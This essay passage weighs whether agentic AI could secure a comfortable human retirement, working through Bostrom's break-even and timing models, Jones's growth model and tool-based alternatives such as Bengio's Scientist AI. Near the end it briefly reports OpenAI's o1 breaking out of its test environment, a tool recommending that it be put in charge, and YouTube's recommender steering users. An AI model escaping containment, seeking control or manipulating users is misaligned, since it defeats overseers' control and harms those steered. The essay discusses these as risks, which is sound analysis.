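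Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where Millidge reposted *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, disagreed about how the aristocrats had fared. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others objected that this leaves out the many families who lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. The argument also relies too much on Britain, which had only 168 English and 154 Scottish peers in 1707, while Europe as a whole had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles. Barnett's claim that many prospered is probably true, but nobody in the discussion had figures for what happened to the typical noble family, so it doesn't show how likely a family was to prosper.

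Retired humans might keep their relative position better than the aristocrats did. As a commenter told Barnett, ordinary people caught up with the nobility by earning wages, and AIs may not earn much more than it costs to run them. If one AI asked for higher pay, its employer could copy another instead. Most of the income in the earlier example would then go to the owners of machines and energy, who are human at the start. The aristocrats were also only about 2 per cent of Europeans, and other people eventually outvoted them. Retired humans would be the whole electorate, unless AIs got the vote.

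### Would voters keep paying themselves?

Rich countries already support many people who don't work. Barnett and colleagues note that the growth in social spending over the past century has gone mostly to people who find it hardest to work and would produce the least if they did, such as the old, the disabled and parents of young children. They expect governments to treat everyone this way once machines do the work. If social spending keeps rising with national income, as it has in nearly every country, governments should become more generous as the world gets richer.

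We can't tell from this history why spending rose. Over the same hundred years, countries grew richer, but they also needed educated workers and large armies, and most adults gained the vote. The trend fits both Barnett and colleagues' explanation and Kulveit and colleagues'. To tell them apart, we need to look at how rich states treat people they can easily afford to help but don't depend on.

Rich democracies spend a good deal on severely disabled people who will never work, which suggests that governments do help people they have no economic use for. But disabled citizens and their families have votes. Wealth alone has not made governments generous to people outside the electorate, since foreign aid to poor people abroad is tiny beside what rich countries spend on social programmes at home.

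Pensioners today need the consent of taxpayers who would rather keep their money. In a fully automated country, nearly every voter would live on payments or capital, so a party that promised to abolish the payments would lose. As long as elections decide what the government does, people who produce nothing might be safer than pensioners are now.

A majority could still turn on a minority. If 51 per cent of voters shared all the payments among themselves, each would receive nearly twice as much. Today, a country that impoverished half its people would lose their work and taxes, and might face strikes or a civil war. With an automated economy and police force, it would lose very little. Recent immigrants or a disliked religious group would have good reason to worry, even in a country with honest elections.

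The larger danger is that governments might stop accepting election results. A president who refused to leave office today would need soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. In an automated state, he might only need the AI systems to obey him. Those systems could also be voters' best protection, if their developers trained them to follow the constitution and refuse illegal orders. Voters, or courts acting for them, would need to control that training before anyone tried to misuse the systems.

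### How secure is "secure"?

A comfortable retirement has to last, and small yearly risks add up. If the chance of losing a retirement income is *p* each year, the chance of still having it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, a person has about a 60 per cent chance of keeping the income for 50 years, compared with about 95 per cent at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

| Yearly chance of losing the income | Kept for 50 years | Kept for 100 years | Kept for 500 years |
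|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 60.6% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

The last column matters because Barnett and colleagues hope that medicine will reverse ageing. A 1 per cent annual risk of losing their income may seem tolerable to someone aged 70, but it would almost certainly ruin someone who lived for centuries.

A second source of income would help. Suppose Anna has shares and a government payment, and each has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing permanently. If the two risks were independent, she would have about an 84 per cent chance of still having at least one of them after 50 years. But the government that makes the payment also enforces her ownership of the shares, and a ruler who stopped the payment might well seize the shares too. Shares in several countries would protect her better, as long as those countries did not all change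 in the same way.

A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent is a demanding standard for any government, since it means one failure in a thousand years on average. Norway has been independent only since 1905, and even though it is one of the world's best-run democracies, it lost control of its own government when Germany occupied it from 1940 to 1945. One invasion is far too little evidence for an estimate, and Norwegians did not all lose their incomes.

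The risk may also change over time. If it started at 1 per cent a year and halved every ten years as new institutions proved themselves, the chance of keeping the income for 50 years would be about 86 per cent. Gradual disempowerment would instead raise the risk over time, because people would become less able to resist each new cut. If the risk started at only 0.1 per cent a year but doubled every ten years, the chance would be about 65 per cent, and most of the danger would come in the last two decades.

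## How much risk of catastrophe would be worth taking for it?

Agentic AI could give humans a comfortable retirement, but it could also kill everyone before they could enjoy it. Barnett argues that the benefits outweigh this danger for people now alive. Whether that is right depends partly on how large a risk the benefits could justify.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) offers a way to calculate how much risk is worth taking. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the same arithmetic works for agentic AI. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and counts only people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation might kill the patient today, but the disease will kill him soon without it. Bostrom rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone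 who declines to play is safe, whereas disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people every day.

### The break-even risk

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it has a probability *p* of killing everyone immediately, average remaining life expectancy is (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *p* is below about 97 per cent.

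The same reasoning works for quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year by how good it is, with 1 for full health. Let *Q*₀ be the number of such years a person can expect without the AI, and *Q*₁ the number if the launch succeeds. The launch neither raises nor lowers the expected total when

(1 − *p*) × *Q*₁ = *Q*₀

which gives the break-even risk:

*p* = 1 − *Q*₀ / *Q*₁

The result is the risk at which a person who cared only about their own expected total would be indifferent between launching now and never launching. It is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

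The 97 per cent figure comes almost entirely from the extra centuries of life. If a launch adds only 20 years to people's remaining 40, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the break-even risk at 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also becomes twice as good.

In these calculations, *p* is the probability that everyone dies, which may be lower than the probability that the AI is misaligned. Bostrom thinks people might well survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still, plausibly even 100 per cent on his assumptions. This fits Barnett's expectation that many unaligned AIs would live peacefully with humans. But for the risk to be worth taking, survivors would have to live well for long enough to make up for the deaths of the others.

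### A retirement without the extra centuries

Barnett promised comfort, which need not include a cure for ageing. The break-even formula shows how much difference this makes. The following figures are an illustration with invented values, and they assume that:

- people have 40 years left on average, at a quality of 0.8, if nobody builds agentic AI;
- a comfortable retirement raises the quality to 1.0;
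- a catastrophe kills everyone immediately, and otherwise the retirement is certain;
- life would not improve without agentic AI;
- nothing matters except the length and quality of the lives of people now alive.

Without agentic AI, each person can expect 40 more years at a quality of 0.8, or 32 quality-adjusted years. If the retirement raises quality to 1 without lengthening life, they can expect 40, so the break-even risk of catastrophe is 1 − 32/40, or 20 per cent. If it also adds ten years of life, the break-even risk rises to 36 per cent.

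| Years of life in retirement | Break-even risk | With a 3% yearly discount | With diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| 50 | 36% | 27% | 28% |
| 100 | 68% | 42% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 55% | 92% |
| 1,400 | 98% | 55% | 94% |

The last two columns apply two of Bostrom's refinements, one at a time. Someone who discounts the future at 3 per cent values a year of life about 3 per cent less for each year they have to wait for it. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years lived today, and the break-even risk falls to 55 per cent.

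Diminishing returns mean that ten extra years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. To account for this, Bostrom in effect raises the number of quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, his main value, which he takes from studies in health economics. This is a mild correction, because a person with these preferences would still accept a 40 per cent risk of immediate death to double their remaining life, whereas Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip on those terms. Anyone more cautious would accept less risk than the last column shows.

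The 20 per cent figure may also be too high, because it depends on an assumption about how bad life is now. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. They therefore valued their present life at 11/12 of a healthy one or more, which is at least about 0.92. If 0.92 is right for everyone else, a retirement that only improves the quality of life justifies a risk of about 8 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the patients were judging health rather than freedom from work or poverty, but most people's lives are probably better than the 20 per cent figure implies.

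The retirement could also fail without killing anyone. If there were a 10 per cent chance that people would survive in such poverty that they could expect only 10 quality-adjusted years, the largest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 20 to 12.5 per cent. Some failures might be worse than death. One reader of Bostrom's paper feared that AI would let a few powerful people keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Such years would have a negative weight, and even a small chance of many of them could outweigh a comfortable retirement.

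Radical life extension would justify a greater risk than comfort alone would. Barnett and colleagues hope that medicine will reverse ageing, but people could be rich and secure even if nobody found a cure. The cure would also be worth much less if the retirement were insecure. If retirees had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing their income, and this loss killed them, their life expectancy would be 93 years instead of 1,400. The highest risk of catastrophe worth taking would then fall from Bostrom's 97 per cent to 57 per cent.

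### How long would it be worth waiting?

Developers can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. People will die during the wait, so Bostrom compares those deaths with the lives that safety research saves.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by 5 percentage points. About 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, but half of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so their deaths reduce the expected share of survivors by only about 1.25 points. Later, each year of research removes less risk, and more of the people who die waiting would have survived a launch. The gains and losses from waiting another year balance after 9.4 years, when the risk is just under 19 per cent. About a fifth of the people now alive will have died by then, but 64 per cent of everyone now alive can expect to survive the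 launch, compared with 50 per cent if developers launch at once.

Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) · ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p*₀ is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not pay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

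| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if progress on safety is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. For example, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice in this model is to launch immediately. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the best choice is instead to wait 29 years, because the centuries after a launch then count for much less.

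People lose far less by waiting if the retirement does not lengthen life. In Bostrom's model, someone who dies while waiting loses about 1,400 years of life, whereas someone who dies while waiting for a modest retirement misses only a slight improvement in the years they would have had anyway. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent now, a year's delay in Bostrom's model is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to about 7.8 per cent. For the retirement that raises quality of life from 0.8 to 1.0, lowering the risk to 9.7 per cent is enough.

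A launch that looks better than never launching can therefore look worse than waiting. Suppose everyone has exactly 40 years left. At a 10 per cent risk, launching the modest retirement now gives each person an expected 0.9 × 40 = 36 quality-adjusted years, compared with 32 without it. If ten years of research would halve the risk, waiting would give each person ten years at a quality of 0.8, then a 95 per cent chance of thirty years at 1.0, for an expected total of 36.5 quality-adjusted years. Waiting is better, even though the 10 per cent risk is only half the level at which launching now would break even with never launching.

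Better medicine would also make Bostrom's longer retirement worth waiting for. He finds that if the death rate fell sharply before the launch, the best pause would lengthen, from 1.3 to 6.3 years in one of his scenarios. Bostrom concedes that such medicine could postpone the best launch date considerably, but a reader complained that he never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it did, people might get much of the extra life without the risk of launching superintelligence.

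### Why pause late?

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic because researchers can't yet study the system that will matter most. Bostrom expects moderate progress before developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), then a burst of progress once they can test it and use it to help with research. In his scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years and by 25 per cent over the next year. After that, progress slows because the easiest problems have been solved.

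These assumptions favour a short pause after AGI exists but before its developers deploy it widely, a strategy Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk of launching today would be 50 per cent, and research lowers that risk by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years, which covers both periods of fast progress. The risk at launch is still about 20 per cent.

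When Bostrom lets developers choose how quickly they reach AGI as well as how long they pause, the best plan in many scenarios is to reach it sooner. If AGI is five years away by default and the initial risk is 20 per cent, developers should reach it at once if they can and then pause for 1.3 years, which means deploying it 3.7 years sooner than they otherwise would have. This result depends on a burst of safety progress once researchers can test the finished system, which Bostrom assumes and does not derive from evidence. If those tests taught researchers little, reaching AGI early would only make the danger come sooner.

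Bostrom also considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its real risk. A system with an 80 per cent risk would fail four tests out of five on average. Developers who start out unsure of the risk should launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. But testing helps only if developers are willing to act on bad results.

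Bostrom worries that pauses at the wrong time, or of the wrong kind, could do harm. People might stop believing warnings after an early pause that achieved nothing. Development might move to secret military projects, or faster chips might accumulate during a ban and make progress more sudden when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He thinks it is safer for a leading company to pause and use up its lead, because the pause ends when its rivals catch up. But that lead is currently a few months at most, shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

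### Whose risk, and whose benefit?

The break-even risk for an individual can be far from the average. If retirement brought full quality of life and ten extra years, an old woman with ten years left at a quality of 0.6 could expect 20 quality-adjusted years with it and 6 without it, so her break-even risk would be 70 per cent. A young man with 60 years left at 0.9 could expect 70 with it and 54 without it, so his would be 23 per cent. The woman also has less time to wait for a safer launch.

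Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because old, sick or poor people have less to lose and more to gain. The argument works only if the benefits reach them. A poor person with no shares or government pension might face the same risk of extinction as everyone else but not get the retirement.

Bostrom accepts that much longer waits would be justified if we gave more weight to the young, who could lose the full life that people who have reached 70 have already had. But he rejects that weighting. He thinks people believe life after 70 adds little because old age now brings illness and loneliness, and a cure for ageing would remove those reasons. Someone defending a retirement without the cure can't use this argument.

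### How much is extra wealth worth?

Barnett's claim rests on economic growth, whereas most of Bostrom's numbers come from longer lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modelled the risk that growth alone could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each year of use. People should keep using it as long as

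*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. With *v* at 6, the cost of using the AI for a year is equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption, and the benefit is 10 per cent. As people get richer, *v* rises because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. They should stop when it reaches 10.

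How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. At *γ* = 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33 per cent. At *γ* = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, since 2 × 6 is more than 10. Jones made up both yearly risks to show how the trade works.

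His second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI, which makes it easier to compare with Bostrom's. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. In two columns, AI also halves the death rate, so people live for 200 years instead of 100.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
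| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7 per cent, because at *γ* = 2 well-being has a ceiling. If an average American's well-being is 6 today, the ceiling is 7, however much they consume. The break-even formula then gives an acceptable risk of 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, which would gradually bring people closer to the ceiling anyway. Allowing for this halves the acceptable risk to about 7 per cent.

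The size of the economy therefore matters less for the retirement claim than it first appears. If the alternative is staying at today's income for ever, then at *γ* = 2 doubling everyone's income justifies a risk of about 8 per cent, and a tenfold increase justifies 13 per cent. People may need tenfold growth to stay comfortable once their share of output has shrunk, but most of the income beyond that would do little to justify a risk of extinction.

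Poor people have more to gain from growth. If *γ* is 1, Chanda, who earns $2,000 a year in the earlier example, would value a year of her life at only about three times her yearly consumption. She should accept a yearly risk of 2 per cent, which an average American should refuse, provided that her own income grew by 10 per cent a year. If the growth went to other people, she would take the risk without gaining anything.

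Jones gets much higher figures when AI makes people live longer, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. This agrees with Bostrom's result. But even if lifespans double, the highest acceptable risk at *γ* = 2 or 3 is less than a third, far below 97 per cent. Jones leaves out the option of waiting for a safer AI. According to Bostrom, Houlden (2024) has extended the model to include growth from other sources and the safety progress that a pause or more investment could bring.

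### Killing most people to benefit a few

Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. One reader thought this undermined the whole argument. In the simple model, a procedure that would certainly kill 97 per cent of humanity and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years is exactly as good as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the procedure horrifying, but the reader argued that the gamble is worse, at least for anyone who cares a little about later generations, because the survivors of the procedure could have children and rebuild.

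Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out diminishing returns and fairness, which is why he built the other models. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were the same. A lottery that kills some people and spares others also leaves people with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians would object to even if everyone had the same chance.

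The first reply is fair, but the later models also recommend launching at high risk. In the basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32 per cent. The difference between killing people and letting them die is also less clear than Bostrom suggests, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting people die. People accept small risks to strangers whenever they drive, so the objection doesn't rule out every such gamble, but it does show that a rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify one. Jones likewise treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of a tenth of the population, though he acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse.

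### What people want besides a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed that Bostrom, long a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk, had written a paper that counts only people now alive. Bostrom states this limit openly and leaves other views for later. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone attacks it, while policymakers may still take it literally. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent to the risk, which bears on who may decide as well as what is best.

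Answering similar criticism elsewhere, Bostrom said that he considered the person-affecting view only one plausible part of a more complicated morality, and thought it useful to examine the parts one at a time. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but someone who uses his figures to defend building AI also has to say how much weight the other parts should get.

Häggström also objects that, even if only living people count, Bostrom measures only how long and how well they live, but people care about what happens to others too. He suspects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 per cent. Other readers mentioned that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they can understand.

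Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for their relatives to roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because few people have the opposite wish. Bostrom thought it belonged in a separate analysis. Another participant doubted that the wish was strong, pointing to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change. Critics replied that governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Both sides are partly right, since people can care about humanity's future without caring about it as much as they care about their own families.

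Even moderate concern for humanity's survival greatly lowers the risk worth taking for a modest retirement. Suppose the end of humanity would be as bad for each person as losing 32 quality-adjusted years, on top of their own death. The break-even risk for 40 years of comfortable retirement then falls from 20 to 11 per cent, and the figure for 50 years falls from 36 to 22 per cent. For a life of 1,400 years, it falls only from 98 to 96 per cent, unless people's concern for humanity grows along with what they stand to gain.

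One reader tested Bostrom's timing model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the earlier example, where a 50 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, they would wait nearly 20 years to launch instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

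## Could people have the same benefits without agentic AI?

AI that only answers questions, makes predictions or carries out limited tasks might supply most of the wealth and medicine that people hope to get from agents. If it could, a comfortable retirement would not by itself justify building agents. Similarly, the heart patient in Bostrom's comparison would have much less reason to risk surgery if a pill could treat most of his disease.

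### Services that end with the task

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that people could get superhuman abilities from a large collection of AI services. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, Drexler described a service as doing something that someone wants with limited time and resources. One of his examples is translation, which may require a great deal of knowledge about the world but no plans beyond the text being translated. People could combine services for larger jobs. To build a hospital, they might use one service to draft designs and another to look for faults, then choose a design themselves. Some services would develop new services, so AI research could speed up without any system that pursues long-term goals.

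This plan keeps nearly all the benefits in principle, because Drexler expects services to cover almost every task people want to automate. It gives up the convenience of handing a system a broad aim and leaving it alone for years. Drexler thinks this is a small loss, because human oversight makes the results more useful and competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. He allows for agents as one product among many, and he takes the dangers seriously. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

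Developers now adapt large general models to many tasks. The same model can translate a letter or, with extra software, run a business. The safety of a service therefore depends less on what the model can do than on how people set it up, and they can change the setup.

### A scientist that leaves the experiments to people

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build the limits into the model itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that proposes theories to explain data and estimates how likely statements are to be true. In medical research, it would suggest several explanations for a disease and the experiments that would best tell them apart. Human researchers would run the experiments and feed the results back in. The system could also act as a guardrail by checking an AI agent's proposed actions and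 blocking those too likely to cause harm.

This plan keeps much of the medical benefit. Non-agentic AI has already greatly improved predictions of how proteins fold. But a Scientist AI would not drive lorries, look after patients or run factories, so people would miss most of the growth that comes from replacing workers. They would keep their jobs and wages for longer, and governments would still need them. They would not have the retirement that Barnett describes, though they might not need it.

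Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). In August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, with drug discovery among the hoped-for uses. The main result so far is a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

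The training method distinguishes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat" from "the Earth is flat". The model has to explain why people wrote what they did, and one possible explanation is that they were wrong. The method also never rewards the model for what happens after people act on its answers, so training doesn't encourage it to steer them.

Training could still produce a dangerous model by accident. To limit the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues group all possible models by how closely they match the training target. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous models in any group before training, and *C* the most that training can multiply that fraction. Then

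chance of a dangerous model ≤ *C* × *R*

As an illustration, if at most one model in a million is dangerous in every group, and training multiplies this by no more than a hundred, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers about safety, and they expect *C* to be small because nothing in training favours such answers. Both expectations rest on argument rather than measurement, though LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments that would test the assumptions. The result does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the model.

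In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on pressing global problems, Bengio said LawZero still had to build the system and show that it loses no ability. He expects training it to cost about as much as training today's models. He also said the next step after the guardrail would be an agent. Someone with an honest predictor can ask how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal safely, and take the best one. Bengio hopes to prove that this agent would be safe too. But if a predictor is so easy to turn into an agent, other people could do it without his precautions.

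### Where to draw the line

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, accept some agents and reject others. They describe five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The whole program |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
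| Tool call | How to use a function | Which functions the program uses |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including writing and running new code | Only the original request |

They oppose only the fifth and last level, at which a system can write and run code beyond limits that people have set. They used research, surveys, news reports and products to judge how greater autonomy would affect values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. For example, an inaccurate model that only answers questions gives a wrong answer, but if it takes many steps, each mistake can build on the one before. Their conclusion is a careful judgement and not based on a count of accidents, so we can't use it to work out how much safer the fourth level is than the fifth.

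Mitchell and colleagues would keep many of the everyday benefits of agents, such as guiding a blind person up a busy staircase or organising someone's documents. People would give up systems that can build whatever new tools a job requires. But a multi-step agent with access to email, a bank account and a translation program might still run the translation business used at the start as an example of agentic AI. A ban on only the highest level would therefore still allow some of the agents Barnett has in mind.

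### Why would anyone choose an agent?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that tool AIs will lose to agents because people slow the tools down. If human decisions take up half the time in a process, automating the rest can at most double its speed. If they take up a tenth, the limit is a tenfold increase. The delay is a severe handicap in high-speed share trading or a drone battle. It matters less in drug research, where many people can check many designs at once, though paying them adds to the cost.

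People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves and the programs caught their blunders. By about 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even slips of the mouse. In a situation like that, requiring human approval would take time without making anyone safer. But chess players agree on what counts as winning. When people approve a plan for a city or a hospital, they are also deciding what they want, and a better planner can't make that decision for them.

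Branwen also argues that agents learn more. A program that studies random movements of a robot arm may never see the arm pick anything up, while one that controls the arm can repeat whatever nearly worked. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool.

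That last point is true, but it leaves open how large the difference is. Many of the "actions" that Branwen counts happen inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or which data to learn from next. AlphaGo practised on a simulated board. A tool could have most of these advantages without planning years ahead or acting on the outside world. The argument is stronger for work such as running a warehouse, where the only way to learn may be to try things and see what happens.

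Tools may also become agents without anyone intending it. Google Maps only suggests routes, but Branwen points out that Google earns money from its use and probably adjusts it constantly to increase that use. Drivers follow the routes, which changes the traffic and produces new data. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of feedback in training, but a company that sells predictions would have good commercial reasons to allow it. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, points out that a very capable tool, when asked for the best plan, may recommend putting itself in charge, because it is the most useful resource the user has.

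### How much do agents add in practice?

Companies began to market AI agents heavily in late 2024. Mitchell and colleagues list driverless cars and products that arrange meetings or write personalised social media posts. The British research funder ARIA describes systems that form hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and start again. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) calls existing systems "early shoots" but says they have the potential for a massive acceleration. Such a system does what a Scientist AI would do, but also runs the experiments instead of leaving them to human researchers.

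*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that user demand is driving the push towards agents. As an example of what can go wrong, it describes how OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. This saved someone from having to fix the test, but the same initiative makes agents hard to contain, as the break-ins of 2026 showed on a larger scale.

All this shows that companies want agents, but not how much more agents achieve than the same models under supervision. To find out, researchers could give one model the same tasks twice, once acting alone and once with a person approving each important step, and compare the cost, speed and errors. The best figure in Branwen's essay comes from YouTube, where engineers replaced a system that predicted which video people would watch next with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. One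 engineer called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". YouTube gained by influencing its users, who may not have benefited.

### Would anyone hold back?

Even if tools were better for humanity, a company or country might still build agents to get ahead of its rivals. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies expect to fall out of the race if they put safety first and their rivals don't, and that governments avoid regulation for similar reasons. He thinks most companies would choose a safe system if it were equally capable. It would be harder to persuade them to add a guardrail to an agent, because a monitor as large as the agent would roughly double the computing cost.

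*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that holding back on agents could backfire. If people will build agents anyway, better planning tools will make those agents more powerful from the start. The post considers whether developers should therefore speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools. But better tools could also help people design guardrails and find security flaws before the agents arrive, so it is unclear whether people or agents would gain more.

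Tools can also cause a catastrophe in human hands. Stuxnet, a computer worm with no goals of its own, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges as its designers intended. Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than people losing control of AI, partly, he says, because he sees a way to prevent the loss of control. Misuse is a reason to restrict powerful AI of any kind, but it does not favour agents over tools, because a dictator with only tools would still depend on people to carry out his orders.

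### When would tools be the better choice?

A longer version of the break-even formula can compare the two. *Q*₀ is again what a person can expect without new AI, and *B* is the number of extra quality-adjusted years that agentic AI brings if it succeeds. Tools bring a fraction *f* of *B*. The chance that everyone dies is *p*ₐ with agents and *p*ₜ with tools. Tools are better when

(1 − *p*ₜ) × (*Q*₀ + *f* × *B*) > (1 − *p*ₐ) × (*Q*₀ + *B*)

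For the modest retirement, which improves life without lengthening it, *Q*₀ is 32 and *B* is 8. If agents carry a 10 per cent risk, people can expect 36 quality-adjusted years. If tools carry a 2 per cent risk, they must bring people to 36.7 years to match that, which is 4.7 of the possible 8 extra years. So tools are better if *f* is above 59 per cent.

The table gives the smallest *f* at which tools match agents, assuming the risk from tools is 2 per cent. All the risk figures are invented.

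| Risk with agents | Better life, same length | Better life, ten years longer | 1,400 years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| 10% | 59% | 77% | 92% |
| 20% | 8% | 49% | 81% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In the first column, tools are the better choice even if they bring only part of the benefit. In the last column, they must bring nearly all of it unless agents are very dangerous. A treatment that added 50 good years would provide less than 4 per cent of what a life of 1,400 years adds. In that case, the choice depends mostly on whether people could cure ageing with tools. A Scientist AI might be enough if the obstacle is a lack of good theories and experiments, but agents might find a cure much sooner if the obstacle is a shortage of skilled laboratory workers.

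For income, *f* is probably higher than a comparison of growth rates suggests, because extra money matters less as people get richer. If agents raised everyone's income tenfold and tools only doubled it, tools would bring 11 per cent of the extra income but 56 per cent of the extra well-being, at *γ* = 2 in Jones's model. Humans would also keep more of what tools produce. An economy that grew fivefold and belonged entirely to humans would give them as much income as one that grew a hundredfold and left them 5 per cent. Someone who fears that agents would make human effort pointless might accept an even lower *f*.

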